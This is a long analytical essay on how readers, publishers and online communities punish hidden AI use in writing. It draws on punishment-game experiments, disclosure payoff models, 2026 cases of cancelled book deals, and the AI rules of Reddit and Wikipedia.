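So readers who want to be known for valuing honesty could do at least as well by praising people who disclose AI use as by attacking people who hide it. Praise also directly rewards the discloser. But there is little sign that people online have started praising disclosure, and attacks are easier to share.

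### Why online punishment overshoots

In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, one bystander faced one offender and paid for every point deducted. If a hundred bystanders had each behaved like the average one, they would have taken 4,200 points from an offender who had only 100, and spent 1,400 of their own. That expense might have made them hesitate, but a hostile comment takes almost no effort. Each critic also decides separately what the author deserves, so an author can receive thousands of rebukes from people who each thought a mild one was fair.

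Platforms also reward angry comments. William Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021) and found that people whose outraged posts earned more likes and shares later posted more outrage. But too much punishment can turn the audience against the punishers. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found that participants admired a single angry comment on an offensive post, but when the same comment was one of many, it looked more like bullying and they felt more sympathy for the offender.

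*Morality in the anthropocene* (2024), a review of this research, suggests that bystander punishment may have evolved in small groups to deter cheating, and that it works only when people have to keep cooperating with the same group. That condition may hold on a forum with regular members. Outsiders who join a pile-on won't deal with the author again and won't be there to notice if she starts disclosing AI use, so they can't do the other part of enforcement, which is to stop punishing people once they comply.

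### What happens when the wrong people pay

Most public goods experiments tell players exactly what the others contributed. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni sometimes showed players a wrong figure. Players still punished heavily, even when the figures were worthless. When the errors were more than slight, punishment failed to establish cooperation and left the groups poorer. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) likewise found that ordinary punishment made groups worse off when players had imperfect information. Very severe punishment raised cooperation, but its costs cancelled the benefit.

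Deterrence depends on the difference between what offenders and innocent people lose. Suppose that readers take 60 points from anyone they accuse of hiding AI use. If they never make mistakes, an author who hides AI use loses 60 points and one who uses no AI loses nothing. With the error rates of the Reddit crowd that judged images and videos, the first loses 48 on average and the second loses 20, so the difference falls from 60 points to 28.

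The accuser's motives matter as well. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, changed the bystander game by paying some bystanders to punish. A player with $20 chose between keeping it and splitting it equally with someone else. Players shared less when they knew the punisher earned money by punishing than when there was no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no detectable difference in the single-round game.

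In a version with repeated rounds, unpaid punishers took money from 8% of players who had shared fairly, and paid punishers from 23%. But sharing had already dropped in the first round with paid punishers, before they had taken money from anyone. Alam and Rai think that a player who suspects the punisher of wanting the bonus can't tell what behaviour the punishment is supposed to teach, or trust that sharing fairly will protect her. Sharing improved in a further experiment in which paid punishers always punished selfish players and never fair ones, but within eight rounds it didn't catch up with sharing under unpaid punishers.

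Some online accusers also profit from punishing, because a successful exposure brings followers and advertising income. An author who thinks accusers want an audience has less reason to believe that honesty will protect her. Alam and Rai found a partial remedy, which was to allow punishers to act only against selfish players. Under that rule, sharing rose with both paid and unpaid punishers, and it rose more with paid ones. A forum can't rule out mistakes that way, but it could require evidence before anyone names an author.

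People don't seem to see the danger of paying punishers. When Alam and Rai let the receiving players choose, 42.5% asked for a paid punisher, more than chose an unpaid one or none. They expected to earn more, but choosing a punisher who was paid and could punish severely left them with about 20% less than they would have earned with no punisher.

### Punishing hiding or punishing use

The experiment closest to the disclosure question suggests that many people punish AI use itself. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus. The rules allowed some of them to press a button to see a chatbot's answer, which was always right. A second group, 491 people recruited to represent the British population, could then spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of people who had scored full marks.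 Each penny spent destroyed five pence of a bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

| Tasks solved with AI | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who had never had access to the chatbot lost 9.8%, so some participants destroyed money even when there was no offence to punish. Losses rose with AI use, although nobody in the "observed" column had concealed anything. Participants who rated AI users as lazier tended to destroy more of those users' money. People who said they had used no AI lost slightly more than those whom the software showed to have used none, presumably because some participants didn't believe them. People who reported heavy use themselves lost only three or four points less than those whose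 heavy use the software revealed.

By these figures, a worker who used AI on all five tasks keeps about 68% of his bonus if he admits it and about 88% if he claims to have used none. If exposed liars were treated like the people whose full use was visible, and kept 64%, lying would pay unless the chance of exposure was above roughly 86%. But the experiment had no exposed liars, who might lose more, and its task was counting emojis, which is very different from writing a novel. Participants also had to report a number, whereas most authors can say nothing.

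A payoff table shows how the target of the punishment changes the choice. Ann, the novelist from the earlier examples, has written a book with AI that would earn 100 if nobody knew about the AI. The chance that someone exposes her is 30%.

| What readers take away | Ann discloses | Ann hides, nobody notices | Ann hides, someone exposes her | Average from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for using AI, admitted or exposed | 70 | 100 | 70 | 91 |
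| 60 for using AI, admitted or exposed | 40 | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| 30 for hiding only | 100 | 100 | 70 | 91 |
| 10 for using AI, and 50 more for hiding it | 90 | 100 | 40 | 82 |

In the first two rows, readers punish admitted and exposed use equally, so Ann does better by hiding. If she discloses, she receives the full penalty for certain, but if she hides, she receives it only 30% of the time. Harsher punishment cannot reverse this, because doubling the penalty from 30 to 60 also doubles what she gains by hiding, from 21 to 42. She would be indifferent only if exposure were certain. In the last two rows, readers reserve some punishment for concealment, and she does better by disclosing.

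The extra penalty for hiding has to be large when detection is poor. If readers take *u* for using AI and a further *h* for hiding it, and the chance of exposure is β, disclosing costs *u* and hiding costs β(*u* + *h*) on average. Disclosure pays when

*h* > *u*(1 − β)/β.

At a 30% chance of exposure, the penalty for concealment must be at least 2.3 times the penalty for use, and at 10% it must be at least nine times. If readers imposed a 32% penalty for admitted use, as participants did in the emoji experiment, and exposed 30% of those who hid it, even a complete boycott of every exposed book would not be enough. Lowering *u*, the penalty for use, is an easier way to meet the condition.

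Readers who think AI has no place in fiction can reply that they want less AI use, not more labels. Punishing use does discourage some of it. In the first row, Ann's average penalty for hidden AI use is 9, so she would give it up if it saved her less than 9 worth of work. If it saved her more, she would use it and say nothing. Readers who want to avoid AI novels would then have fewer labels to go by and would have to rely on detection or suspicion, both of which are error-prone.

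They could also fairly say that declining to buy a labelled book isn't punishment, since nobody owes an author a sale. But the lost sale enters Ann's calculation in the same way as an angry review, and the more readers dislike admitted AI use, the more harshly they have to punish hiding it. *u* may fall on its own. In the emoji experiment, people who used chatbots more often increased their punishment less as the amount of AI someone had used rose.

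## Book publishing in 2026: how accusations ended contracts

Novelists usually need a literary agent to reach editors at traditional publishers, so a suspicious agent or editor can harm them far more than an angry reader can. In 2026, a newspaper, a pseudonymous account, a publisher and others raised suspicions that some novelists had hidden their use of AI. Agents and publishers then cancelled deals, including one reportedly worth $2.4 million. The novelists deny using AI to write their books.

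### *Shy Girl*, March

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the five largest American publishers, acquired it, released it in Britain that autumn and planned a US edition for April 2026. Readers had complained about the prose for months (Publishers Weekly, *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers*, 2026), but Hachette removed the book from its website only in March 2026, shortly after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use. Hachette told Somers that it had decided to cancel before the Times article appeared (*Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*, 2026). It also discontinued the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 copies.

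The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports that Pangram rated 78% of the text as AI-generated. The Times ran several detectors and pointed to gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives. Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length but made no definitive statement about the claims, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). Ballard says that she is pursuing legal action and that a friend who edited the book used AI without telling her.

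Hachette requires submissions to be original and asks authors to disclose AI use, according to Pajiba's *Publisher Hachette Cancels Horror Novel Shy Girl Over Suspected AI Use*. If Ballard's account is true, she had nothing to disclose because she didn't know AI had been used. The industry consultant Thad McIllroy complained that Hachette gave her no chance to defend herself. He also doubted that nobody there had noticed the online debate, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them. If he is right, readers' suspicion had little effect on its own, and Hachette acted once a national newspaper reported on it.

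### Jerry Falade's auction, July

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, had never published a novel when fourteen publishers bid for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer reported at $2.4 million. On 29 July, after allegations of AI use spread, his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, they told publishers they couldn't verify that Falade had written all of it.

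The agency had asked Falade about AI while it was offering the book to publishers. Marc Gerald, one of its agents, said they could no longer substantiate what Falade had told them, and the agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade denies the allegations and says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a critical blog post, observes that nobody had to show that a machine wrote the book. The deal ended without a hearing or appeal because the book's human origin was in doubt.

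A client who changes his story gives an agent a fair reason to worry, because the agent vouches for him. But the agency hasn't said publicly what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Falade revised a small detail or admitted something important.

### Thélyson Orélien, September to November

Thélyson Orélien, a 38-year-old Haitian-Canadian, won France's Prix du Roman Fnac with his debut, *C'était ça ou mourir*. *I didn’t use AI to write my novel* (Nwafor, 2026) reports that accusations of AI use soon overshadowed the award. A pseudonymous account on X had posted Pangram results that rated the novel 100% AI-generated. *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that by 29 September the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, had dropped the novel from its longlist. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has a commercial interest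 in these disputes. Orélien denied the claim and said he had drafted the novel in 2019, years before ChatGPT.

His Quebec publisher, Boréal, at first stood by the book, confirming on 14 October that it would keep selling it, as Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) reports. Orélien had by then admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, which damages his credibility but doesn't show who wrote the novel. Within days he stopped compiling evidence that he hadn't used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026).

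Boréal ended the relationship later that month. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, the stored information about how a file was made. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal also said it couldn't establish how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer. Metadata is better evidence than a screenshot of a detector score, but it may not show whether a chatbot wrote a chapter or only corrected its spelling.

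In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its translation of Orélien's novel, which it had planned for spring 2027. It objected specifically to undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). This is the clearest example of a publisher punishing concealment, although Rowohlt acted after Boréal had admitted that it didn't know what AI had done.

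### *Wild Horse Country*, November

The agent Sara O'Keefe described her precautions with *Wild Horse Country*, a love story by the debut novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, in a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. O'Keefe had asked O'Connor Mertens about AI on their first call, and the answer was a firm no. The agency's contract prohibits AI beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through two detectors, and both classified them as human-written.

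One morning in November, a British publisher told her that Pangram had indicated AI text. O'Connor Mertens said she had used only Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools. The same day, O'Keefe wrote to colleagues that she had dropped her client "out of an abundance of caution" and would undo every deal already agreed. The 11 drafts didn't change her mind. O'Keefe gave no score, so readers of the letter couldn't judge how strong the result was. O'Connor Mertens told The Bookseller that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book herself (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). She is taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026).

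O'Keefe's caution makes sense from an agent's position. If she keeps a client who turns out to have used AI, editors may stop trusting her other submissions. If she drops an honest client, she loses the commission on one author. Suppose she would lose nine times as much from the first mistake as from the second. Counting only her own losses, she should drop an author whenever she thinks the chance of AI use is above 10%, even though nine in ten authors dropped at that level of suspicion would be innocent.

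### The route from suspicion to punishment

| Book | Who raised the suspicion | Who imposed the loss | Rule or stated ground | Evidence they relied on | Author's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Readers, then the New York Times | Hachette | Work must be original and authors must declare AI use | Its own review, with detector output already public | Says she is pursuing legal action |
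| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Unattributed allegations | His agents | They couldn't verify authorship | His changed account | Described his evidence in public |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | Pseudonymous account on X | The Goncourt, Boréal, Rowohlt | Undisclosed AI use (Rowohlt) | Detector output, then file metadata | Began compiling evidence, then stopped |
| *Wild Horse Country* | A British publisher | Her agent | Agency clause against AI | One detector out of three | Taking legal advice |

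None of the four appears to have had an appeal to anyone independent, or even the kind of internal appeal that Amazon offers.

Only O'Keefe cited a contract clause written for AI. An executive at one of the five largest publishers told To Vima that the company had chosen not to add one because the technology was changing too fast. Penguin Random House relies on a requirement that work be "original" and trains its editors to discuss AI with authors. Much of the enforcement in these cases was therefore informal. Gatekeepers used their general freedom to stop doing business with someone, under pressure from the press and public.

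That freedom also lets a publisher do nothing. In the summer of 2026 The Atlantic reported that H.M. Wolfe's bestselling romance *Daggermouth* had hallmarks of AI use. It cited a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University ran the book through Pangram. Wolfe denied it, and Simon & Schuster stood by her, saying nobody should draw conclusions from tools that produce false positives. Chakrabarty suspects a commercial motive, since the book was already a success. His suspicion fits the earlier model, in which a platform earns most by not punishing AI work that sells well. But the risk of false positives is also a good reason, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

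### Rejections nobody hears about

Kate McKean, a literary agent, writes in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (2026) that most agents don't run AI detectors on submissions. She says about one in a thousand do, which is a figure of speech, not a count. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, also thinks the online panic bears little resemblance to what agencies and publishers do.

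But McKean would reject a stranger's manuscript if she suspected AI, without needing a detector or any proof, even if she thought the book was great. She would expect another agent to pick it up if it was honest work. The author would never learn why she had turned it down. Nobody can count rejections like these, so the four cancelled books are probably a small, unusually visible part of the enforcement.

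McKean's submission form also requires writers to say whether they used AI, and she writes, "If you click yes, you don't get to query me." That makes *f* zero in the earlier formula, so a writer who has already used AI can only lose by admitting it. The form may still discourage writers from using AI, which is presumably what McKean wants.

Agents also disagree about which uses of AI count. McKean doesn't count using ChatGPT for research, but she does count asking a chatbot for feedback on the plot. Under Amazon's rules, a writer who took such feedback and wrote every sentence herself would not have to disclose it. Some agents told To Vima that they refuse anyone who uses AI even for research, and others avoid asking.

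Admitting AI use had smaller consequences for one nonfiction writer. The agent Emma Dries turned the writer down for often using AI, though for inspiration and not for writing. But the writer already had several other offers, and Dries thinks the subject may never come up with whoever signs them. Differing standards among agents therefore weaken enforcement, because a writer can go to an agent who doesn't ask.

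### Copyright and trust

Publishers have a legal reason to care how an author wrote a book. US copyright doesn't protect text that a machine generated without enough human authorship. A publisher pays for the exclusive right to sell a novel, but if the text has no copyright, a rival can print it without paying for the rights. This risk applies mainly to passages copied from a chatbot. Literary agents told To Vima that almost everything else is a grey area.

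Copyright gives a publisher a reason to ask its authors about AI but not to tell readers, so a book can satisfy the publisher's lawyers and still carry no label. The case for telling readers depends on trust. Hachette cited its commitment to "original creative expression" when it cancelled *Shy Girl*, and Rowohlt argued that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship. James Daunt, who runs the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, says it goes to great lengths not to sell AI books and removes any it finds from its website.

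The book industry researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that restrictions on authors' use of AI tend to reflect a market position more than a purely ethical principle. She also noted that publishers are adopting AI themselves. Hachette allows it for work it calls "operational", including some marketing text, but concedes that the boundary with "creative" work can be hard to define. According to The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*, bestselling authors complained anonymously in a WIRED feature that large publishers had forced AI tools into their workflow, and that this led to invented quotations. Publishers might find it easier to persuade authors that disclosure is fair if they disclosed their own use of AI.

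### Do accusations fall unevenly?

Falade called the accusations against him racially motivated, and Emily Bender has raised a similar concern about how publishing treats Black authors. Four books are too few to test for racial bias, and nobody knows how many other manuscripts people checked, who wrote them or what made the checkers suspicious.

Checking some groups of authors more than others can mislead even if the detector never makes a mistake. Suppose two groups of 1,000 authors each include 100 who hide AI use. If editors check 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, they expose 60 authors in the first and 20 in the second. Someone who saw only the exposed authors would conclude that hiding AI use was three times as common in the first group. Publishers could avoid this by checking every manuscript or a random sample, instead of only those that make someone uneasy.

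Newcomers also seem more exposed. Falade, Orélien and O'Connor Mertens were all publishing their first novels, while Wolfe already had a bestseller and a publisher willing to defend her. An established writer can point to books she published before chatbots existed, but this doesn't prevent accusations. A detector also flagged the work of the novelist Rene Denfeld, who suggested in The Week's *When bots write books* that detectors flag authors whose stolen books were used to train AI.

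According to 凤凰网, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz told WIRED that she feared a witch hunt almost as soon as the *Shy Girl* story broke. She reasoned that anyone can accuse anyone of using AI, and that the harm may already be done even without solid evidence.

### Coral Hart

The South African romance writer who calls herself Coral Hart has published more than 370 books in 20 months and talks openly about writing them with AI. She devises the concept, characters and outline, and then AI drafts and edits the text (The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months*, 2026). She has faced abuse and death threats, and Wilkins's *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (2026) reports "tens of thousands" of hate messages.

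Hart doesn't seem to have lost many sales because of the abuse. She reports selling over a million books and earning more than $1 million. The sales figure is uncertain, because an account of her first year, repeated by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gave about 50,000 copies across 200 novels. Sales may have jumped after the publicity, or one figure may include copies that the other leaves out, such as free ones.

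Her openness is also limited. Coral Hart is a pseudonym, and she sells the novels under other pen names, so the hatred is directed at a name that isn't on the covers. According to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, which summarises a New York Times report, she deliberately conceals her use of AI from the people who buy the books. Her human proofreader looks for "AI tells" as well as errors.

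The penalties that ended the four deals would be hard to apply to her. She has no agent to drop her and no publisher to cancel a contract, and Amazon's self-publishing service requires her to disclose AI-generated content to Amazon but not to her readers. Public anger therefore falls on her openness about how she works, which a disclosure norm should encourage. Some of that anger is surely about the number of books and about AI itself, but other authors who use AI will still notice what happened to her when she spoke up.

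A survey of more than 1,200 authors by BookBub, a book promotion service, found that about a third used generative AI for plotting or writing, mostly without telling readers. Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them on Amazon, told the Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine."

Disclosure doesn't always bring this kind of punishment. In his book on AI and truth, Steven Rosenbaum acknowledged using language models. His critics objected to the book's invented quotations, which would have been a failure whether or not he had disclosed using AI.

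### Marks for human-written books

Some organisations instead label books that people wrote. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets members add a "human authored" mark after signing a statement that the label is true. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own logo in March 2026, with support from the classicist Mary Beard. The Spectator Australia also describes "Human-written" stickers that the publisher Faber put on Sarah Hall's novel *Helm*, and an "Organic Literature" certificate from Books By People, which works with publishing houses.

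The Guild's mark relies on an author's word, and critics told To Vima that an honour system lacks the enforcement power to deal with the problem. McKean suggests a free version, a sentence on the manuscript saying that the work is human-made, and says it will do no harm but may do no good. An author who signs a false statement has lied rather than just left off an AI label, so exposure would be more damaging, but signing doesn't make exposure more likely.

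If the marks spread, readers would draw conclusions from their absence. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 novels involved AI. The table shows how what readers could infer from an unmarked book changes as more human authors adopt the mark.

| Human-written novels with the mark | AI novels with a false mark | Unmarked novels that involved AI | Marked novels that involved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
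| 50% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark when few authors use it. But if 90% of human authors use it honestly, an unmarked novel probably involved AI, so leaving the mark off is close to admitting AI use. This is the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

Unless somebody checked, the marks would give dishonest authors less reason to stay silent and more reason to lie. If readers value an AI-assisted novel at 80% of a human one, as in the earlier example, an unmarked book in the third row is worth about 0.84 to them and an openly labelled one 0.80. Compared with labelling her book openly, an author gains only 0.04 by staying silent but 0.20 by signing a false statement.

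They would also burden the remaining human authors. In the third row, 70 people wrote their novels alone but have no mark, perhaps because their publisher didn't take part or they object to certifying that they are human. Readers would undervalue their books by 16%. The Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to prove their humanity, and its own scheme is voluntary, but a voluntary mark that nearly everyone uses puts much the same pressure on the rest as a compulsory one.

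A mark also needs an agreed meaning. The Spectator Australia attributes most of the trouble to the failure to agree on which uses of AI are appropriate. Members of the Society of Authors have disagreed about this too. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* reports that the society withdrew from its charter after a backlash, about a week after launching it.

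## Online communities that make and police their own rules

Many people who post online have no agent or publisher to lose. On Reddit, Wikipedia and most open-source software projects, volunteers write and enforce the rules on AI, and the most they can usually do is remove someone's work or exclude the person. Some offline groups have kept order for generations with little more than these penalties, but only under certain conditions, which some online communities meet much better than others.

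### Ranchers who ignored the law

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle. The law on who paid for the damage varied within the county, but this mostly didn't change how people behaved. Nearly everyone believed that owners were responsible for their animals, whatever the law, and that a good neighbour put up with minor damage.

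People kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down the offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. If the account got too far out of balance, the first penalty was gossip, which was usually enough. After that, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, but few people went to court.

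Gossip worked because these people also shared water supplies, fences and a volunteer fire department, and expected to keep sharing them for years. It failed with a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who didn't care what his neighbours thought. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care about the opinion of other large ranchers, but he didn't. The association's president explained that Ellis, who had been in the county for ten years, hadn't been there very long.

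In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson called groups like this close-knit, meaning that power is widely spread among the members and news about who misbehaved travels easily. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture, drew on studies of people who share irrigation systems, forests and fisheries. Groups that had managed a shared resource for a long time tended to have these features, among others:

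- It is clear who belongs to the group and who doesn't.
- Most people bound by the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are members or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply and locally.

Ostrom also found that letting people talk reduced overuse in experiments. This matches the finding from the punishment games that communication best predicted whether punishment helped. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, rules that outsiders or powerful insiders impose have less legitimacy, and people break them more often.

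The main resource that online communities share is attention. Forum readers spend time on each post because they assume somebody put effort into it, and every generated post that turns out to be worthless makes them a little less willing to do so. Like the ranchers, forum members can write rules and watch one another. It is harder for them to establish who is a member, because on most sites anyone can open an account in a minute and abandon it just as fast.

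### What happens when a forum posts its rules

Newcomers can't follow norms they don't know about. Reddit consists of many thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators set their own rules in addition to the company's. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators. For 29 days in 2016, software randomly chose which discussions would open with a short statement of the rules. The statement listed jokes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice as things moderators would remove, and gave the number of moderators. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions carried the statement, so it couldn't influence their decisions.

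The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 18,264 comments from first-time commenters. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules without the statement. The statement raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70%.

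The moderators may still have ended up with more work. If discussions without the statement attracted 100 comments from newcomers, about 48 would break the rules. With the statement, there would be 170 comments, and about 66 would break them. In a preliminary analysis, Matias (2016) found that total comment removals rose by 36% in ordinary discussions. In 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where the statement was longer and worded differently, newcomers commented much less.

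Matias's study is good evidence that stating a norm improves compliance, even among strangers. Matias couldn't tell whether the statement changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment, but a forum benefits either way. A bigger problem arises in applying the result to AI. Moderators in the study could see whether a comment was a joke, but moderators often can't tell whether a newcomer used AI, and the newcomer knows this.

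### How many forums have rules about AI

For *AI Rules* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to find the rules about AI. Among the 227,737 subreddits present both times, the share with such a rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and among the largest 1% it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The share is probably higher now, because these figures are two years old and the number of subreddits with AI rules had doubled in 16 months.

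The researchers sorted 4,458 AI rules by what they demanded. A rule could fit more than one description.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24% |
| Explicitly allows some uses | 19% |
| Requires disclosure | 18% |
| Requires posts to be AI-made | 1% |

In late 2024, more than 300,000 subreddits had only about 800 rules calling for disclosure of AI use. Most other AI rules prohibited its use. More than half of the AI rules concerned images or art, and fewer than 7% mentioned text. When they gave a reason, it was most often low quality, inauthenticity or low effort. Only 3% cited ethics.

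A forum without a rule on AI may still have a norm about it. Moderators usually write rules after an incident, and Lloyd and colleagues suggest that AI rules show where members turned out to disagree. Social support groups were less likely to have such rules, perhaps because their members already agreed that a person in distress should hear from another person. One exception is a forum for people taking Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, which has a rule encouraging members to disclose AI use (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026, *Follow the Rules (or Not)*). Mittal, Kasson and colleagues consider outright bans and mandatory disclosure too rigid and impractical for health forums.

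### Bans, quotas and tags

Subreddits have widely differing rules on AI content. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) classified the rules of 80 subreddits about art, design and AI tools. Some remove anything made even partly with AI and may ban the person who posted it. Others allow one AI post per member per week, or require a flair, which is a coloured label under the post's title. r/aianimeart accepts only AI images. r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image came from an AI tool, so a member who tries to enforce disclosure by asking breaks the rules.

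r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people in relationships with chatbots, requires posts outside certain threads to be at least 95% human-written, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* notes that members of r/RealOrAI, who judge whether images are real, may not use AI to write their comments. Both groups welcome discussion of AI but treat using it to write to other members as a breach of trust.

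Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site run by a non-profit organisation, lets authors add the tag "Created Using Generative AI" to a story, and readers can filter out everything that carries it. The site allows AI stories and doesn't require the tag, so its volunteers have no reason to investigate a story that readers suspect is AI-generated. Only other fans can enforce the norm of disclosure, mostly through comments.

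Filtering is a gentler penalty than an angry review, because readers who dislike AI stories never see them and those who remain have accepted the label. An author who discloses loses some readers but no income, since authors can't sell their stories on the site. That should make disclosure easier than it is for a novelist. But many fan fiction authors write for comments and praise, and filtering reduces those too. The tag works best for authors who want readers who don't mind AI.

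### What moderators do all day

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023. Together, the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers looked for forums that restricted AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about forums that welcome it.

Most of the moderators tried to identify AI writing by its style. Six also checked the person's history, for instance whether a polished essay came from someone whose other comments were short and clumsy. Four knew their subject well enough to notice false claims. A moderator of r/museum said a previously unknown 16th-century French painter would raise suspicion. Six pasted posts into detection software, which few of them trusted. One tool that r/WritingPrompts tested flagged every poem as AI because the texts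 were so short.

Checking a post this way takes much longer than generating one. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where answers are long and detailed, described having to read each suspicious answer in full. Moderators also worried about accusing the wrong person, so some watched an account for a while before acting, and those of r/changemyview tried to talk to the user first. These are examples of Ostrom's graduated penalties, and they take even more time. The moderators of r/WritingPrompts instead told members that anyone using AI would be banned.

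Seven moderators thought that AI posts had become less common after their forums adopted rules, but nobody verified this, and moderators only know about the posts they catch. The moderators were mostly confident in their detection methods, which worried the researchers because people's intuitions about AI text are often wrong.

Later events at r/changemyview, where members try to persuade one another, support that worry. The forum's two moderators in the study had seemed less concerned about AI than most. In 2025 members were outraged to learn that University of Zurich researchers had been posting undisclosed AI comments in their debates. The moderators hadn't caught the comments and found out because the researchers told them.

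Among the communities in the interviews, r/CryptoCurrency came closest to testing a disclosure rule. In late 2022 and early 2023, the forum let people write part of a post with AI if they disclosed it. According to one of its moderators, many people didn't, and the quality of posts fell. Members discussed the problem and voted to ban AI. The forum met several of Ostrom's conditions, including giving members a real say in the rules, but the disclosure rule still failed within months. The forum's subject probably contributed, because some people posted fake research there to promote a coin and could make money by hiding their use of AI.

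A ban on AI writing is simpler to explain than a disclosure rule, but it penalizes disclosure, as does the literary agent Kate McKean's submission form, which turns away anyone who admits using AI. Moderators delete any post labelled as AI writing, so the AI writing that remains will be unlabelled.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have also moved towards prohibition. In late 2023 some of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find poor AI text and fix or delete it, without aiming to ban AI. A widely read advice page asked editors who used AI to name the model in the short note that accompanies each edit, but this never became a binding rule.

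In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete a page at once if it contains clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's output, such as references to books or papers that don't exist, or text in which the chatbot addresses its user. Normally, volunteers discuss a proposed deletion for about a week. The rule avoids most of the difficulties of detection because it requires evidence that almost no human writer would produce. However, it doesn't catch pages whose authors remove these signs, which can take only a few minutes.

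In 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a broader policy that prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to help with translation. The policy warns that some people naturally write like a chatbot and that style alone doesn't justify punishing them. Volunteers can check whether the sources support the text and review the editor's other contributions, which Wikipedia keeps on public record. Someone who breaks the policy typically gets increasingly stern warnings, and then an administrator may block the account.

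Estimates of compliance are old and rough. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff used AI detectors calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024. Neither rule existed then, so this figure is only a baseline for measuring compliance.

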